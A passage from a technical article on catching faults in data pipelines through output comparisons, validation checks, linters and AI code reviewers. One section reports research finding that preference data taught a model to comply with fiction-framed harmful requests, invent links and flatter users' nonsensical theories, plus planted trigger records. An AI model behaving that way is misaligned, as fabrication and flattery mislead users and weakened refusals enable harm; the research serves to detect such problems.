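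Matching shows which records are unchanged, altered, dropped or added. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference between two versions of a database table exactly. Each row of the old version counts as −1 and each row of the new version as +1. The counts for identical rows add up to 0 where the versions agree, and the rows with any other total make up the difference. A changed label therefore appears as two rows, the old one with −1 and the new one with +1. Recognising them as the same message requires a shared key, such as a message number.

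This calculation took 5 to 7 minutes on a 100 GB table with ordinary database commands. The command that Gou and colleagues built took 0.2 to 3.3 seconds when the table had a key, depending on how many rows had changed. Most of these researchers work for the company that makes the database. Their command is fast because it reads only what has been written since the two versions split, so it may help less if a pipeline rewrites its whole output. Even 5 to 7 minutes is acceptable, and running the pipeline a second time will often take longer.

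Next, the author counts how many records went through each branch of the changed code. In the two-line change, 18,000 messages took the new branch and 18,000 are missing from the output, so the branch accounts for the whole loss. A count of zero would mean the branch never ran, so an empty list of differences would not be evidence that the branch is safe.

The author then breaks each group down by slice, using a property that doesn't come from the changed step, and attaches the result to the review. For the two-line change, the reviewer might see this:

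```
Input: 1,000,000 messages (frozen copy)
Unchanged 982,000   Altered 0   Dropped 18,000   Added 0
Branch "language == ERROR": 18,000 messages
Dropped, by account language:
    English         3,000 of 940,000    (0.3%)
    Other          15,000 of  60,000   (25.0%)
Examples: 20 messages from each non-empty group
```

Somebody still has to read the examples, because the counts don't show whether the lost messages were worth keeping. Reading can also reveal a slice that nobody thought to count. If the team had broken down the losses only by month, the table would have looked harmless. But in a random sample of 20 dropped messages, about 17 would be in a language other than English. Even in a sample of ten, the chance of seeing no such messages would be about one in 60 million. Unchanged messages are worth reading too, since a rule meant to remove empty forms may have left most of them in.

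The comparison does not show that the old output was right. If the old code dropped most Finnish messages and the new code does the same, the comparison won't reveal that they are missing.

### Why reading a random sample isn't enough

Reading the new output, which many teams would find more natural than comparing it with the old, can't reveal the 18,000 messages that the two-line change dropped, however much they read. It would also be hard to notice that non-English messages have become scarcer. A random sample of 200 messages would contain about 12 non-English ones before the change and about 9 after it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

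Altered records do remain in the output, but a reader needs luck to find them. Suppose a change to the labelling code alters a share p of all labels. A randomly chosen label is unaffected with probability 1 − p. If a reader chooses n labels independently, all of them are unaffected with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one altered label is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 100 of 1,000,000 labels change, p is 0.0001, and a sample of 200 contains an altered label with a probability of 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. Setting the formula equal to 0.95 and solving for n gives

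n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

which is about 30,000 labels.

| Labels read | Chance of seeing a change that affects 1 label in 10,000 | Chance of seeing a change that affects 1 label in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Reading 30,000 labels at ten seconds each would take 83 hours. The real figure is higher, because readers don't notice every wrong label they see. If the reader recognises only half of the wrong labels, p in the formula halves and the sample has to double to 60,000.

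A comparison lists all 100 changed labels, with the old and new values side by side. A reviewer could read the whole list in about 17 minutes.

### A filter compared with its absence

The best public example of such a comparison involves C4, a large collection of English web text used to train Google's T5 and other models. One of C4's filters discarded every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without that filter.

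| | Without the blocklist | With the blocklist | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Tokens | 198 billion | 156 billion | 21% |

The two losses differ because the discarded pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. A long page is more likely to contain a listed word. A team that counted only documents would have underestimated how much text the filter removed.

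Dodge and colleagues then took a random sample of 100,000 discarded pages and used software to group them by topic. Only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Finally, they used a separate model to estimate each page's dialect and broke the losses down by dialect.

| Estimated dialect | Share of pages the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
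| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The dialect model was trained on tweets, so it may have misjudged many web pages, and its estimates don't identify who wrote the pages. Still, a gap between 42% and 6.2% would be a good reason to stop and read some of the discarded pages.

A reviewer could have asked for the same tables before C4 existed, since producing them only requires running the pipeline with and without one filter. This comparison also finds faults that were already in the pipeline, because it doesn't use the existing output as the standard. Audits of other filters have found similar patterns. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a study of a filter for image-text data, cites earlier work showing that GPT-3's quality filter favoured text from larger, wealthier and urban schools.

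It helps if a pipeline saves the records it removes. Hugging Face's listing *fineweb-2*, for the multilingual web dataset FineWeb2, includes a separate folder of removed records for at least one language, so outsiders can read them without rebuilding the dataset.

### Following one record through the pipeline

A comparison of final outputs shows that a message has gone missing but not which step dropped it. To find out, a team can have every step write down the identifiers of the records it receives and what it did with them. The history of one lost message might look like this:

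```
48213   read              kept
48213   strip header      altered
48213   detect language   skipped: detector returned ERROR
```

Checking each step separately doesn't fully replace comparing the data before and after a change. Google's *Data Processing Pipelines*, a chapter of its handbook on running reliable services, describes a step that adds a field for a later step to process. The later step isn't written to handle the field and drops it. Both steps work as their owners intended, so both pass their own checks, but the data never reaches the user.

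Tracing gets harder when steps combine records, for example by joining a table of customers to a table of emails. *Messy Code Makes Managing ML Pipelines Difficult?* (Schelter and Grafberger, 2024) presents a prototype that carries a hidden column through such steps. For each output row, the column records which input rows produced it.

They also tested whether people could add tracing by hand. Nine specialists in machine learning or data engineering had an hour to extend an unfamiliar pipeline that processed product reviews. One of their two tasks was to mark which products and ratings had ended up in the training data, and only two participants managed it. The time limit explains part of this, because the other task took at least 35 minutes, and the two who succeeded at tracing needed only 20 and 25 minutes. But people changing a pipeline under a deadline are also short of time, so a team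 that wants traces is probably better off building them into the pipeline than asking for them with each change.

### When the output varies from run to run

A pipeline that uses a language model to write or label records may give different results each time it runs, even if the code has not changed. To remove much of this variation, a team can fix the seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices, and store the model's responses to replay when the pipeline repeats a request. The experiments in *Towards Interactively Improving ML Data Preparation Code via "Shadow Pipelines"* (Grafberger, Groth and Schelter, 2024) used both methods, replaying stored answers from a language model and a translation service.

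If the pipeline draws random numbers for all messages from one sequence, skipping a single message shifts the numbers for every message after it, and thousands of unrelated records change. Deriving a separate seed from each message's identifier avoids this. Stored responses help only while the requests stay the same, so if a change rewords the labelling instruction, the team must call the model again.

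In that case, the team can run the old code twice and use the difference between those two runs as a baseline. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* gives similar advice for comparing models: run both on the same sample, look at the cases where they differ most, and make sure that a model compared with itself shows little or no difference. In this invented example, an engineer has reworded the instruction for a model that labels customer messages:

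| Labels that differ | Old code run twice | Old code against new code |
|---|---|---|
| English messages | 18,800 (2.0%) | 18,900 (2.0%) |
| Non-English messages | 1,200 (2.0%) | 4,200 (7.0%) |
| All messages | 20,000 (2.0%) | 23,100 (2.3%) |

The breakdown shows that the new wording changed about 3,000 non-English labels beyond the usual variation, although a reviewer could easily dismiss the bottom row as noise. It doesn't show which of the 4,200 they were. More runs of the old code would help, since the new wording is more likely to have changed a label that had come out the same five times than one that changes every time.

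*Testora* (2025) describes a tool that does something similar for ordinary software. It builds the versions of a program from before and after a pull request, runs the same generated tests on both, and reruns any test whose output differed, to avoid reporting differences that appear only on some runs.

### When a change should alter every record

If the company replaces its translation model, every translated message will probably differ from the old version, and a list of a million differences is useless. Sometimes the team can cancel out the intended effect before comparing. If a new step converts all text to lower case, the author can convert the old output to lower case too, and any remaining differences are unintended. An author can also split a large change in two. The first part reorganises the code and should alter no records, so reviewers only have to judge how the second, smaller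 part changes the data.

Neither is possible with a new translation model, so the team has to compare measurements, such as the length of each message, its label and whether the pipeline kept it. *Data-Juicer 2.0* (2025) describes a data-processing system that records statistics after every step and reports large changes between steps. For example, if text length falls suddenly after a filter that matches captions to images, the captions may be noisy.

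Software can also group the differences for a person to read. *Illuminating Patterns of Divergence* (Poduri and Tailor, 2025) describes a tool that labels differences as rounding, changed formatting, missing values and so on. A reviewer could then, for example, accept 900,000 formatting changes as a group and concentrate on 300 missing values. Poduri and Tailor report that the tool cut the time to find the cause of a difference from 10 hours to 12 minutes, but they both work for the company that makes it, and nobody independent seems to have confirmed the figure.

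The most direct test is to train models on both versions of the data and compare their scores. *The FineWeb Datasets*, by Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, describes testing design choices this way for FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens. Training the models is expensive, and an overall score can hide damage to a small part of the data, so this test works best alongside the record counts.

### When the pipeline is too large to run twice

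If the team saved the input and output of the last regular run, the author may only have to run the new code on the saved input and compare its output with the saved output. Google's handbook also describes "two-phase mutation", in which the pipeline writes its results to a temporary location and applies them only after a separate check, which can include a comparison with the live data.

Running the new code on only part of the data takes even less compute. Google recommends starting with, for example, a 1% dry run on real data and gradually scaling up. A random 1% of the customer messages would contain about 180 of the 18,000 skipped messages, around 150 of them non-English, which is enough to reveal the problem. But a sample can miss rarer changes. If only 100 labels in the full data change, the sampling formula gives a 37% chance that a sample of 10,000 messages contains none of them.

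Sampling can also break steps that compare records. A random 1% sample includes both copies of a duplicated message only once in 10,000 times, so a fault in duplicate removal would barely show in the comparison. Sampling 1% of customers and taking all their messages keeps most copies together. It would still miss the exemption for Northgate, the customer whose messages skip the duplicate check, unless Northgate was in the sample.

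Google's *Reliable Data Processing with Minimal Toil* (2021) describes adding such gradual releases and automated checks to the scheduled jobs behind Gmail, Drive and other products. Netflix's *The Data Canary* (2026) covers the related case of new catalogue data. One permanent group of servers uses the current catalogue and another receives the new version, so engineers can compare how the service behaves with each.

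A third way to save time is to recompute only what the change affects. Grafberger and colleagues reused intermediate results when testing variants of a pipeline, which made the tests up to 38 times faster without approximating the trained model. After a small code edit, they could update the results up to 626 times faster than with a full rerun. They measured these speedups on an early prototype, with optimisations written by hand and a dataset of 1,000 synthetic rows.

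### When the important input isn't in the sample

A frozen sample may contain no records that reach the changed branch. If 50 of the company's million messages are in Icelandic, a random sample of 10,000 has a 61% chance of containing none of them. Teams can make such gaps less likely by including every record from small slices and adding records that caused trouble in the past. They can then check the branch counts to see whether the sample reaches the changed branch.

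Some failures depend on conditions during the run rather than on the record. The fallback that labels messages "not urgent" runs when the classifier is overloaded. If the author repeats the run when load is low, the classifier handles every message and the fallback never runs, even though the frozen input includes messages from the last outage. To test the fallback, the author has to make the classifier fail on purpose, ideally for the messages that failed during that outage.

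The comparison also can't cover inputs that don't exist yet. When the engineer exempted Northgate from the duplicate check, Northgate's software was still sending each message once. Only tests that run on every new batch could have caught the duplicate messages a year later.

### Tests with known answers

To cover inputs that a random sample might miss, a team can keep a small set of records with correct outputs worked out in advance. Google calls these "golden data" and suggests creating them with test accounts if no correct output exists. The customer-support company might store fifty messages with the correct output for each. These could include a two-word complaint in Portuguese, a message that mixes languages and one with an American date such as 04/03.

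Such a file has a useful side effect in code review. If a change alters the result for a stored message, the test fails until the author either corrects the code or edits the expected answer. The edit then appears in the diff, where the reviewer can see it:

```
- msg_017   "não abre"   keep
+ msg_017   "não abre"   drop
```

A reviewer learns much more about the two-line change from this line than from the code. But the line helps only if reviewers question edits to the expected answers instead of treating them as routine.

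Astronomers use a version of this practice at ALMA, a large radio telescope. *The ALMA Interferometric Pipeline Heuristics* (2023) describes automated tests that run overnight after a change to the pipeline software is merged. The tests process a fixed dataset from beginning to end and compare 19 quantities with saved values, each with its own tolerance. When a value falls outside its tolerance, somebody investigates and either repairs the software or updates the saved value. Tolerances make sense for measurements that vary slightly, but one that is too wide would let a small fault through.

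### Tests of relations

Known answers take time to prepare, so a team will have few of them. Metamorphic tests check how two outputs relate, so they can use any message. For example, adding a blank line to a complaint shouldn't change its label. The team can add a blank line to each of 10,000 messages, label both versions and count how often the labels differ. Other metamorphic tests check the pipeline as a whole. For instance, shuffling the input shouldn't change which messages a length limit removes.

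*Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that applies such tests to successive versions of a text classifier. The tool first creates pairs of original and modified texts and stores them with digital fingerprints, so that a later difference can't come from changed test data. It then runs each version of the classifier on the same pairs and reports whether the share that satisfies each relation has fallen. If the fall is serious enough, it returns an error code that can block the change.

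Relation tests can miss code that is consistently wrong. For example, a labeller that calls every message "not urgent" would pass the blank-line test. The relation itself may also be false. A team might require that capital letters make no difference to the label, but a customer who writes "STILL NO HEATING" could well be in more of a hurry than one who writes it in lower case.

### How well it works

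Much of the case for comparing outputs rests on engineering judgement. Google recommends it in its guides, based on the company's experience, but doesn't report how many faults the comparisons found or missed. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment in which some reviewers of data code received a comparison and others only the diff. The arithmetic shows that a comparison will list records that a random sample would probably miss, but not how often a busy reviewer would read the list and draw the right conclusion.

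Evidence from ordinary software suggests that existing tests are a poor substitute for comparing data before and after a change. *ChangeGuard* (2024), which presents a tool for running old and new code side by side, examined 131 code changes that altered a program's behaviour. The projects' own tests gave different results before and after the change in only 10 cases (7.6%). Most of the other changes had no usable test results, for example because the project didn't build. Among the 39 changes with usable results, the tests detected 10 (26%).

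These were not data pipelines, and many of the changes may have been deliberate improvements that no test needed to catch. But the 92 changes without results show why the summary should always include the number of records compared. Without that number, a review page with no reported differences looks the same whether the comparison found none or never ran.

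## Which faults do automated data checks catch?

A team compares old and new output when somebody proposes a change, but data can also go wrong later, as when Northgate's software starts sending every message three times. Data validation runs automated tests on every batch of data the pipeline produces, so it covers both situations.

Google released TensorFlow Data Validation, its library for automated data checks, as open-source software in September 2018. Mewald and Polyzotis (2018) wrote in *Introducing TensorFlow Data Validation* that such checks are needed because machine-learning data are usually too large to inspect by hand and often keep arriving. By 2019, hundreds of Google's product teams were validating several petabytes of data a day, according to *Data validation for machine learning* (2019), a summary of the company's paper on the system. Amazon's Deequ dates from about the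 same time. Both libraries calculate statistics for each field, such as the number of empty values, and compare them with what the team expects.

### Rules for values and counts

The simplest tests use a schema, which lists the fields a dataset should have, their types and their allowed values. According to TensorFlow, its library detects anomalies including missing fields, out-of-range values and wrong types. The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed had similar rules, including bounds on numbers and a minimum share of non-empty values. One engineer gave an example of what a check should flag: "This data is supposed to have 50 states, there's only 40".

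For the customer messages, the rules might look like this:

```
message_id   unique, never empty
language     one of 40 language codes
label        "urgent" or "not urgent"
sent_at      no later than replied_at
row count    within 5% of the previous batch
```

These rules take little effort and catch many accidents. The `sent_at` rule would expose about half of the American dates that the repair step misreads. If the step reads 03/04 (4 March) as 3 April, the reply appears to come before the message, which breaks the rule. If it reads 04/03 (3 April) as 4 March, the reply only appears slow, so the rule misses the error.

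The two-line change passes all five rules, and the `language` rule gives an engineer a reason to propose it. Before the change, that rule fails because 18,000 messages have an error value in the `language` field. Skipping those messages makes it pass. When a change makes a failing data check pass, a reviewer should therefore ask whether the author repaired the bad records or deleted them.

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a rule-based validator flagged 92 of 140 faulty items, an AI reviewer flagged 65, and the two together flagged 112.

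### Comparing shares with a reference

To find changes that break no rule, a team can compare the new data with a reference, such as last month's batch. For a field with categories, TensorFlow Data Validation can calculate the largest difference between category shares:

d = max |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of category i in the reference and qᵢ is its share in the new data. The library reports an anomaly if d exceeds a threshold the team has set.

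With the two-line change, the share of messages from non-English accounts falls from 6.0% to 4.6%, so d is 1.4 percentage points. A 1-point threshold flags the change, but a 2-point threshold does not. If the team compares the detector's own language field instead, the error value changes most, falling from 1.8% to zero. A 1-point threshold flags that too, but the engineer who wrote the change would expect the errors to disappear and would probably dismiss the alert.

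The same test gives mixed results on other invented faults from the customer-support pipeline.

| Fault | Row count | Field compared | Largest difference | Flagged at 1 point | Flagged at 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines skip detection errors | −1.8% | Account language | 1.4 points | Yes | No |
| Length limit removes 12% of escalations | −0.5% | Escalation label | 0.2 points | No | No |
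| 4,000 urgent messages get the default label | None | Urgency label | 0.4 points | No | No |
| A renamed field gives every message the default label | None | Urgency label | 5.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Northgate sends everything three times | +4.0% | Customer | 3.8 points | Yes | Yes |

The test catches the two faults that affect a large part of the data, but faults in a small slice can easily pass. If a slice with share g loses a fraction x of its records and the rest of the data loses none, the slice's share falls by

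g(1 − g)x / (1 − gx)

Non-English messages make up 6% of the data, so a check that flags only changes of more than 2 percentage points in their share can miss the loss of about 35% of them. With a 1-point threshold, a slice that makes up less than 1% of the data can disappear completely without being flagged.

The team could limit relative changes instead. The non-English share falls by 24% of its former value and the escalation share by 12%, so a limit of 10% would flag both. It would still miss the default label, which lowers the urgent share by 8%. Relative limits also cause false alarms in small slices. If a batch normally contains 50 Icelandic messages, chance can easily raise or lower that number by 14, which is 28%.

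### Why significance tests flag almost everything

Instead of choosing a threshold, a team might use a statistical test and raise an alert when the difference is significant. This works badly on large datasets. Such a test asks whether two samples differ by more than chance would explain if both came from the same source. With n records in each sample, a difference in a share p is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds about

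1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

| Messages in each batch | Smallest significant change in a 6% share |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.66 points |
| 100,000 | 0.21 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 points |

With a million messages, a rise from 6.00% to 6.07% is statistically significant. Customers' behaviour probably varies more than that from week to week, because of a public holiday in one country or a faulty product in another. The test would then correctly flag nearly every batch as different. The team needs to know whether the differences are large enough to matter, which they can't determine by collecting more data.

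### Following groups through the code

A check on the finished dataset can show that the non-English share fell, but not which step caused the drop. *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* (Grafberger, 2024) describes mlinspect, a library that inspects each step. It extracts a graph of operations, such as joins and filters, from a pipeline written with common Python libraries. It then adds code that records how each operation affects the groups the user has named. The user doesn't need to annotate or rewrite the pipeline.

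For the customer messages, the results might be:

| Step | English accounts | Other accounts | Share of other accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read messages | 940,000 | 60,000 | 6.0% |
| Strip headers | 940,000 | 60,000 | 6.0% |
| Drop detection errors | 937,000 | 45,000 | 4.6% |

A reviewer would almost certainly notice the problem in this table. But mlinspect needs code that names its operations, for example by calling a library function to filter a table. The two-line change is in a hand-written loop, so somebody would probably have to rewrite the loop as a library filter before mlinspect could check it.

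Grafberger also worked on mlwhatif, which creates variants of a pipeline and measures how each one affects the model's score. A team could use it to see how the score would change if the pipeline kept the messages with detection errors. Another system, ArgusEyes, screens pipelines for problems and can run as part of the automated tests for every proposed code change.

Grafberger and colleagues acknowledge that these tools have limits. The mlinspect library examines one operation at a time, so it could pass ten guards that each remove a tolerable 10% of the same small slice. Users of all three tools must also know what kind of error they are looking for. In the example, someone has to think of tracking account language.

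Their proposed remedy is the "shadow pipeline", a hidden variant that runs in the background, looks for problems and tries out repairs. They tested three of these on a pipeline that searches social-media posts for signs of depression:

- One looked for groups of test posts on which the pipeline did badly. It found posts in languages other than English and tried translating them.
- Another put typing errors into 10% of the data to see how much the results suffered, then tried a spell-checker.
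- A third estimated which training labels were wrong, flipped them and measured the effect.

The first comes close to what the customer-support company needs, because nobody has to suspect a language problem beforehand. But the experiment with this early prototype measured speed, so it gives little evidence of how often the method would find an unknown fault in real data. The search also uses the test set, so it would find less if the same faulty rule had already removed the difficult messages from that set.

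### Checkers that read the code

A linter is a program that scans code for patterns that often cause trouble. General-purpose linters have difficulty with machine-learning code. A study of 74 projects found that Pylint, a common linter for Python, couldn't reliably check whether the code used the main machine-learning libraries correctly.

Zhang, Cruz and van Deursen (2022), in *Code Smells for Machine Learning Applications*, compiled a catalogue of patterns that a more specialised checker could look for. They searched research papers, web articles, code changes and programmers' questions, collected 31 candidate patterns and kept 22. Nine of these concern data cleaning, and several can silently change which records survive. This invented example contains two of them:

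```
messages.dropna(subset=["text"])
messages = messages.merge(accounts)
```

The first line seems to remove messages with no text. In fact `dropna` returns a new table, which the code never stores, so the empty messages stay in. The second line attaches account details to each message. By default, `merge` drops every message whose customer isn't in the accounts table, and if a customer is listed there twice, it duplicates all that customer's messages. A safer version states what should happen:

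```
messages = messages.dropna(subset=["text"])
messages = messages.merge(accounts, on="customer_id",
                          how="left", validate="many_to_one")
```

Now messages without an account stay in the data, and the program stops if a customer appears twice.

The catalogue also warns against filling a new, empty column with zeros, because later code can't distinguish them from real values. Another entry covers NaN, the value that marks missing data in Python's numerical libraries. NaN doesn't equal itself, so a filter that uses an ordinary equality test to look for missing records finds none.

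Linters can find these mistakes because they are visible in a line or two of code. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out faults that show only in the data, including some kinds of data leakage. The two-line change uses its libraries correctly, so nothing in the catalogue matches it. In one entry, they recommend adding a guard that replaces very small numbers before the code takes a logarithm. That is sensible advice for arithmetic, but a linter can report no problems even when a pipeline's guards are faulty.

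The catalogue will also become outdated as libraries change, and Zhang and colleagues expected three of its entries to become obsolete. They left it to later work to test whether removing the catalogued patterns makes models more accurate.

### Inspecting preference data before training

Some faults are hard to express as a field or a code pattern. Many language models learn partly from preference data, where each record contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Every record may pass its schema check while the preferences together train the model to behave in a way nobody wanted, such as flattering the user. A share test could detect this if the data had a column for that behavior, but it usually doesn't have one.

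In June 2026, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, proposed deriving such columns from a model itself. The method that Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe works roughly like this:

1. Run both answers in each record through a language model. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the model's internal activity into separate features, shows which concepts are active in each answer. One feature might respond to refusals, another to religious texts.
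2. Group features that tend to occur together, and group records whose answers involve similar concepts, ignoring which answer was preferred.
3. For each group of records, calculate how much more often a concept appears in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. Call this the concept's lean.
4. Subtract the lean in the rest of the dataset:

Δ = average lean inside the group − average lean outside it

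The subtraction removes tendencies that run through the whole dataset, such as longer answers winning more often. The researchers screen out noise by splitting the data in half and keeping a result only if Δ has the same sign in both halves. Goodfire's online viewer shows the size of each effect beside its statistical score, with a warning not to read the score as a literal p-value.

Bhalla and colleagues tried this on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs, then trained a model on the data and compared its behaviour with the predictions. Across groups of concepts, the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how the model's behaviour changed (R² = 0.9). A second version, which looks at how particular kinds of prompt affect the answers, reached an R² of only 0.58. The researchers think this is because many of those kinds of prompt each make up about 0.1% of the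 data, or some 260 pairs.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes some of the unintended behaviors that the Dolci dataset teaches. In one cluster of records, the preferred answers complied with harmful requests because they were presented as fiction. After training, the model refused fewer harmful requests. It also gave more links in reply to sensitive questions, and nearly all of them were invented. Its scores on general sycophancy tests hardly changed, even though it had started praising users for nonsensical theories of physics. Another cluster rewarded stories in which characters kill fish by passing gas in a pond, a pattern no one would have thought to test for.

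The researchers had less success with repairs. Their best method, which adjusts the reward during training, restored much of the model's resistance to harmful requests and kept most of its gains elsewhere. For four narrower behaviours, including the physics flattery, the interventions helped on average, but the improvement was statistically reliable only for the invented links. Filtering out the odd fan fiction didn't fully work, possibly because data from an earlier stage of training contained many more of these stories.

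Ai2 (2026), which publishes Dolci, describes the findings similarly and says Goodfire traced part of the safety problem to individual records. This is encouraging, but Goodfire is building the method into a product, and the 0.9 figure comes from one model and one dataset, which also supplied the test prompts. Goodfire also planted records that mention goblins and says its method found and removed their effect, but such a conspicuous word should be easier to find than most accidents.

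The method compares answers that are in the dataset, so it wouldn't reveal 15,000 missing messages. A team might detect such a loss by comparing concepts between the old and new versions of its data. Bhalla and colleagues built a variant for data without preference pairs, but they used it to search a single dataset.

### Setting thresholds

The hard part of most data checks is deciding when to raise an alert. An engineer told Shankar and colleagues that nobody knew how to set alert thresholds. The engineer added that the infrastructure was not the problem, and that some companies now employ whole teams to keep evaluating their models.

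*Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* describes tools that profile a dataset and propose initial rules for it, and algorithms that derive thresholds from past measurements. If the non-English share has stayed between 5.8% and 6.2% for thirty batches, a limit of 0.3 percentage points would rarely cause a false alarm and would easily catch the two-line change.

This approach can miss a fault that the past data already contains. It can also miss a gradual loss if the team compares each batch only with the one before. A share that falls by 0.2 points per batch drops from 6% to 4% in ten batches without triggering an alert, so the team should also compare each batch with a fixed reference.

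A team can also start from the loss it is willing to accept. If the company can tolerate losing 5% of its non-English messages, the formula for a slice's share gives a threshold of 0.28 points. This still requires a judgement, but people outside the engineering team can help decide how many of these customers the company is willing to lose. For code review, the team can run the checks on a frozen input and set much lower thresholds, because changes in customers' behaviour can't affect the comparison.

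### Alerts that nobody reads

Even well-chosen thresholds can produce too many alerts. Suppose the company runs 200 checks a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm. That makes about 730 false alarms a year. If ten real faults occur that year and the checks catch them all, only about 1.4% of alerts indicate real faults.

The interviews suggest this is a common problem. An engineer at the language-technology company said colleagues were "getting bombed" with alerts, while an engineer at a large company could remember only one alert in years that had required someone to get up at night. New engineers at another company found their first on-call shifts so bewildering that they began by shadowing a colleague.

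One remedy is to make the alerts more accurate. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports a method that improved precision (the share of alerts that point to a real problem) by an average factor of 2.1 over an earlier method at a large technology company. The benefit depends on the initial precision. An improvement of this size would raise 40% precision to 84%, but it would raise 1.4% only to about 3%, and engineers would still ignore the alerts.

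One company in the interviews was building a model that decides whether to show an alert based on how often engineers acted on similar ones. This should reduce the number of unhelpful alerts, but if engineers have been ignoring a useful alert, the model will learn to hide it. Experienced engineers preferred to see all the alerts and filter them themselves because they learned something about the system even from false alarms, but this only works while those engineers stay at the company.

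### Rules without an owner

The interviews showed that data checks are hard to maintain after their author leaves. For instance, a newcomer who finds a limit of 0.3 points can't tell whether someone calculated it or guessed. Some participants had tried monitoring services that set the limits automatically, but complained that they couldn't interpret the statistics or act on them.

A rule is easier to inherit if the explanation is stored with it:

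```
check:       share of messages from non-English accounts
allowed:     5.7% to 6.3%
reason:      tolerate losing at most 5% of these messages
owner:       support-data team
on failure:  stop the run
```

If this file is in the same repository as the pipeline, any change that loosens the limit also appears in a diff. Nobody seems to have measured whether teams with such files maintain their checks better, but each rule takes only a few lines of text.

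### When the check itself is faulty

Data checks are programs too, and a faulty one may wrongly report that the data is fine. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe an example in *Auditing the Audit*. They were checking five safety benchmarks by altering the questions and measuring whether two models' scores changed. Their own checking code contained seven silent faults, which they sorted into five classes.

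In one case, the code that altered the questions wrote its changes to a field that the scoring code didn't read. For two benchmarks, every "altered" prompt was identical to the original, so a stable score didn't show how the model handled altered questions. The researchers had already repaired another file with the same problem, and a check of that file found almost no unchanged prompts.

Two of the other faults involved fallbacks. On one benchmark, a program that extracted answers from a model's text could read only 44% of them and counted the rest as wrong. The researchers introduced the second fault later, while repairing the unread field. The scoring code searched for two particular words among the model's 50 most likely next words, usually found neither, and gave the most common answer by default, so the measured effect of rewording the questions was exactly zero. The researchers noticed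 this only because they looked at the raw probabilities behind the scores.

Li and colleagues recommend that every repair include an inspection of the scoring code's raw output and a test that fails on the old, faulty code. Their paper is a case study of one team's benchmark audits, and it doesn't show how often data validators have similar faults. But the same kind of fault could occur in a data pipeline. If someone renames the field `account_language`, and the check on non-English messages treats a missing field as "no difference", the check will pass every batch.

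The customer-support company can test for this by deleting a quarter of the non-English messages from a copy of a good batch and confirming that the check rejects the copy. If the check can't read the field, it will pass the damaged copy. A check that works correctly will also pass it if the threshold is set at 2 points, because the deletion moves the share of non-English messages by only 1.4 points.

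## How well do AI reviewers find faults in data and research code?

He and colleagues followed a software company where AI reviews became far more common than written comments from people. An AI may therefore be the first or only reviewer of a change like the two lines that skip customer messages.

Judging an AI reviewer requires both its recall (the share of faults it finds) and its false-positive rate (the share of correct items it wrongly flags). Recall alone means little, because a reviewer that objects to everything finds every fault. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), researchers asked six models to review statistical claims for any issues, and all six criticised every valid claim. The researchers therefore counted a success only if the model identified the actual flaw.

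### Code that had already passed its tests

The most detailed measurements come from *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a preprint dated November 2026 by Zhaohe Dong, an independent researcher. It examines CrossAudit, a system in which one company's model reviews the work of another company's model. Dong preregistered the studies, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before making any model calls. The study of ordinary code went like this:

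1. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote two solutions to each of 540 short Python problems. It could see each problem's description and some of its tests.
2. Dong ran the solutions on these visible tests and on a larger, hidden set. Solutions that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones counted as faulty, and solutions that passed both counted as correct. There were 110 faulty solutions, and Dong drew 150 of the correct ones at random.
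3. GPT-5.6 Terra read the description, the visible tests and the solution, and listed its objections. If it graded any objection as serious enough to block the code, the solution counted as flagged.
4. It read every solution eight separate times.

One reading flagged 10.7% of the faulty solutions on average. Eight readings together flagged 30.0% of them (95% interval 20.0% to 40.7%) and 16.0% of the correct ones. The eighth reading still raised recall by 1.9 percentage points, so further readings would probably have found more faults and raised more false alarms.

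The 30% applies only to faults that a round of tests had already missed. The two-line change is similar, because it also passes its test. But the programs containing these faults were only a few lines long, and their behaviour didn't depend on a million records that the reviewer couldn't see.

An AI agent designed, ran and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction, and no human rated anything. The model that checked the reports was also one of the reviewers being measured. This is more of a problem for the explanations of why reviewers missed faults than for the recall and false-positive figures, which come from running tests.

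### What the figures mean for 1,000 changes

Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes, of which 20 are faulty. A reviewer with 30% recall and a 16% false-positive rate flags 6 of the faulty changes and about 157 of the 980 correct ones. The team has to investigate about 163 flags to find 6 faults, and the other 14 remain unflagged.

If each flag takes ten minutes to check, the team spends 27 hours, or about four and a half hours per fault found. The reviewer does better than chance, since 3.7% of flagged changes are faulty, compared with 2% of all changes. But 1.7% of unflagged changes are also faulty, so a change that passes review is only slightly less likely to be faulty than one that wasn't reviewed.

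In general, the share of flags that point to a real fault is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

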